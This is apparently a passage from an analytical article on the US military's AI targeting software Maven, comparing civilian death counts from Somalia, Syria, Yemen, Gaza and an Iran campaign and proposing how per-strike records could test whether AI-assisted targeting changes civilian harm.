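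Manson's book gives some reason to suspect that early Maven made mistakes more likely. Its first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10. Somalia may not have counted as new terrain, since engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article). It is convenient for the military to try out software where mistakes have fewer consequences for it, and officers probably also check less there.

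### Whose count

The level of civilian harm in Somalia is uncertain, and so is its cause. In 2020, The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* reported that US Africa Command had so far admitted killing four civilians there: a woman and a child in April 2018, and a man and his infant son in February 2019. The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 also recognises a civilian death in Somalia from an earlier incident, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the think tank New America, which counted between 6 and 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. New America's upper figure is well under half of Airwars' minimum of 79 for two years of that term.

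If Airwars missed or overcounted the same proportion of deaths in both periods, its comparison would still hold. But recording may have improved as the air war attracted more attention.

An official inquiry may not help to judge supervision. The Pentagon investigated the April 2018 strike and acknowledged the two deaths, but found that staff had followed standard operating procedures, according to the file published by The Intercept (2023). The reviewer in that case named time pressure as the biggest factor in the corrected assessment. A strike can therefore pass every required check and still kill the wrong people because the checks were rushed.

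### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in a particular strike sometimes becomes public years later. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press.

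Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

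The algorithm had not made an error that a test of detection would count, since there really was a vehicle. The commander needed to know who was in it, and a box on a video image doesn't tell anyone that. Without Maven, the car might have driven home unnoticed. Better detection gives people more objects to identify, and if they have no better way of identifying them, it can increase the number of mistaken attacks. (It could also have revealed a car full of fighters heading for the raiding party, which is why a commander would want it.)

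A person ordered this attack, so a human was in the loop. Nothing published shows how long the commander had to decide or what else they knew about the vehicle. With troops on the ground nearby, waiting may have seemed dangerous, as it did to the Patriot crews.

The military may not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that when the question of AI came up again, Central Command said it "did not know". If the command can't tell afterwards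 what its software contributed, nobody can work out whether the software's recommendations are wrong more often than people's.

### Deaths in the Iran campaign

Many more people died in Iran than in these earlier campaigns. Three counts for the first 40 days, when American and Israeli forces were both attacking, differ widely. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* presents the findings of Human Rights Activists in Iran, which includes an incident only if at least two independent sources confirm it. Hengaw, another human rights organisation, published *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, gives the Iranian health ministry's total in *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026).

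| Count | All deaths, at least | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, cited by NIAC | 3,468 | Not given separately |
| HRANA | 3,636 | 1,701, and 714 people of unknown status |
| Hengaw | 7,650 | 1,030 |

NIAC considers the civilian figures among the best documented of the conflict, because sources with different methods converge. The first two totals agree closely, but NIAC's own range for civilian deaths runs from 1,030 to 2,362, and civilians make up 13 per cent of the dead in Hengaw's count and at least 47 per cent in HRANA's. Someone could choose between these shares to either praise or condemn American targeting. The near-total internet blackout in Iran must have made all these groups' work harder.

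HRANA also includes "use of artificial intelligence with minimal human oversight" among the patterns that concern it. This may have happened, but lists of damaged buildings and dead civilians don't show whether it did.

After the first 24 days, daily civilian deaths fell much more sharply than the number of targets attacked each day, which fits the critics' case. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (Airwars, 2026) reports that HRANA's parent organisation had documented 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, the 24th day. That is about 60 a day, compared with 16 a day over the remaining 16 days. On the official totals, American forces attacked roughly 370 targets a day in the first period and 290 in the second. Haste at the start could explain the difference, but so could civilians leaving the districts under attack, a change in the kinds of target, or slower reporting of later deaths.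 The death counts also include deaths from Israel's strikes, which the target counts leave out.

### Whose missile

None of these three counts separates deaths by the country that caused them, and data on individual attacks don't solve the problem. Arab News' *Iran, Lebanon bore brunt of missiles and drones launched during war* reports an analysis of at least 7,700 strikes, or series of strikes, that the monitoring group ACLED recorded across the region. About four in ten of these entries, or roughly 3,100, were for Iran, and ACLED attributed most of those to Israel. The White House, however, claimed that American forces alone had hit more than 13,000 targets, so ACLED must have grouped many American strikes together or missed them.

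Airwars examines allegations of civilian harm one at a time. In June it released findings on 1,000 incidents in 14 countries during the 40-day war, according to its *U.S. Forces*. Its running list, *Iran*, had 210 incidents, some from after the April ceasefire. Governments dispute who was responsible even for incidents examined in this detail. Airwars lists 21 to 23 civilian deaths in the city of Lamerd on the first day of the war, and mapped three apparent hits there by the Precision Strike Missile, an American weapon. Central Command denies that its forces struck the city, according to EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026).

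Attribution is easier for the strikes of July to September, for which Airwars names American forces alone. On 1 September, missiles or bombs hit a wedding on the coast of the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) reports that Airwars recorded five deaths there and the Iranian Red Crescent four, while the health minister counted 18 across the country that night. A telecommunications tower stood 110 to 130 metres from the wedding. If the tower was the target, the staff may have identified it correctly but failed to notice the guests, or underestimated the danger to them. Either would be a different failure of supervision from the one at Minab, but death counts alone would not show the difference.

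### Testing the claim of precision

Suppliers and armed forces say AI protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and helps the military win in a "precise" way. An Israeli intelligence official, quoted by the Belgian research group GRIP (2025), made a similar claim about the program that proposes targets in Gaza.

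"Precise" can mean that a missile lands where someone aimed it, or that someone aimed it at the right thing. The missiles at Minab were precise in the first sense. Azmat Khan, a journalist who has investigated American air wars, says in Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) that misidentifying civilians was one of the biggest problems in Iran, as it was in earlier wars. AI could plausibly reduce such errors by combining more sources. Shabibi finds no evidence that it has, but the Somali data are also too weak to show that it made them worse.

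An advocate of AI-assisted targeting could argue that civilian deaths per attack have fallen as the software has improved. Airwars' figures work out to 0.52 for Somalia after Maven's arrival and about 0.22 for the American campaign in Yemen in 2025, where it counted more than 1,000 strikes and at least 224 civilian deaths. HRANA's minimum for Iran is 0.13, or 0.19 if everyone of unknown status was a civilian.

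But the targets changed as well. In Somalia the military mostly hunted people, who live among civilians, while in Iran it also attacked ships, launchers and radars. Civilian deaths per target were much higher in Gaza, where Israel used AI extensively. Israel struck about 480 targets a day in the first weeks, and Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month, or roughly 0.4 per target. American and Israeli forces together attacked Iran at more than twice that pace in the first four days. Differences in civilian deaths per target between campaigns seem to depend far more on what an army attacks and where than on how fast it attacks.

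A few attacks can also shift averages like these sharply. The United States has accepted that it killed 80 people at a Yemeni port and 68 at a detention centre, and those two attacks account for most of the known deaths in a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes.

A proper test would need a record for each strike of:

- whether software proposed or ranked the target, and which version
- how long people reviewed it and which sources they opened
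- the type of target and the rules in force
- whether civilians died, and whether that was because of a wrong identification or because they were near a correct target.

Researchers could then compare similar strikes with and without AI under the same rules. This would work best when units receive the software at different times, because the units still waiting show what would have happened without it. The record should also include the proposals that reviewers rejected. Otherwise a unit whose software proposes many bad targets, all of which its officers reject, would look the same as one with excellent software.

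Only the armed forces have most of this information, but outsiders are an important source on deaths. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year, which few other countries' armed forces do publicly. It acknowledged 153 deaths for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars had documented 30 or more harmful incidents in Yemen, and the Pentagon accepted three, all of which Airwars had referred. The two counts nearly matched in those cases, at 80 and 84 deaths for the port, and the official figure was higher in one of them. The Pentagon and Airwars disagree mostly about which incidents the military accepts. The Pentagon's next report should be the first to cover Iran.

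Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, a faster pace than in the two years after Maven arrived. But it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).
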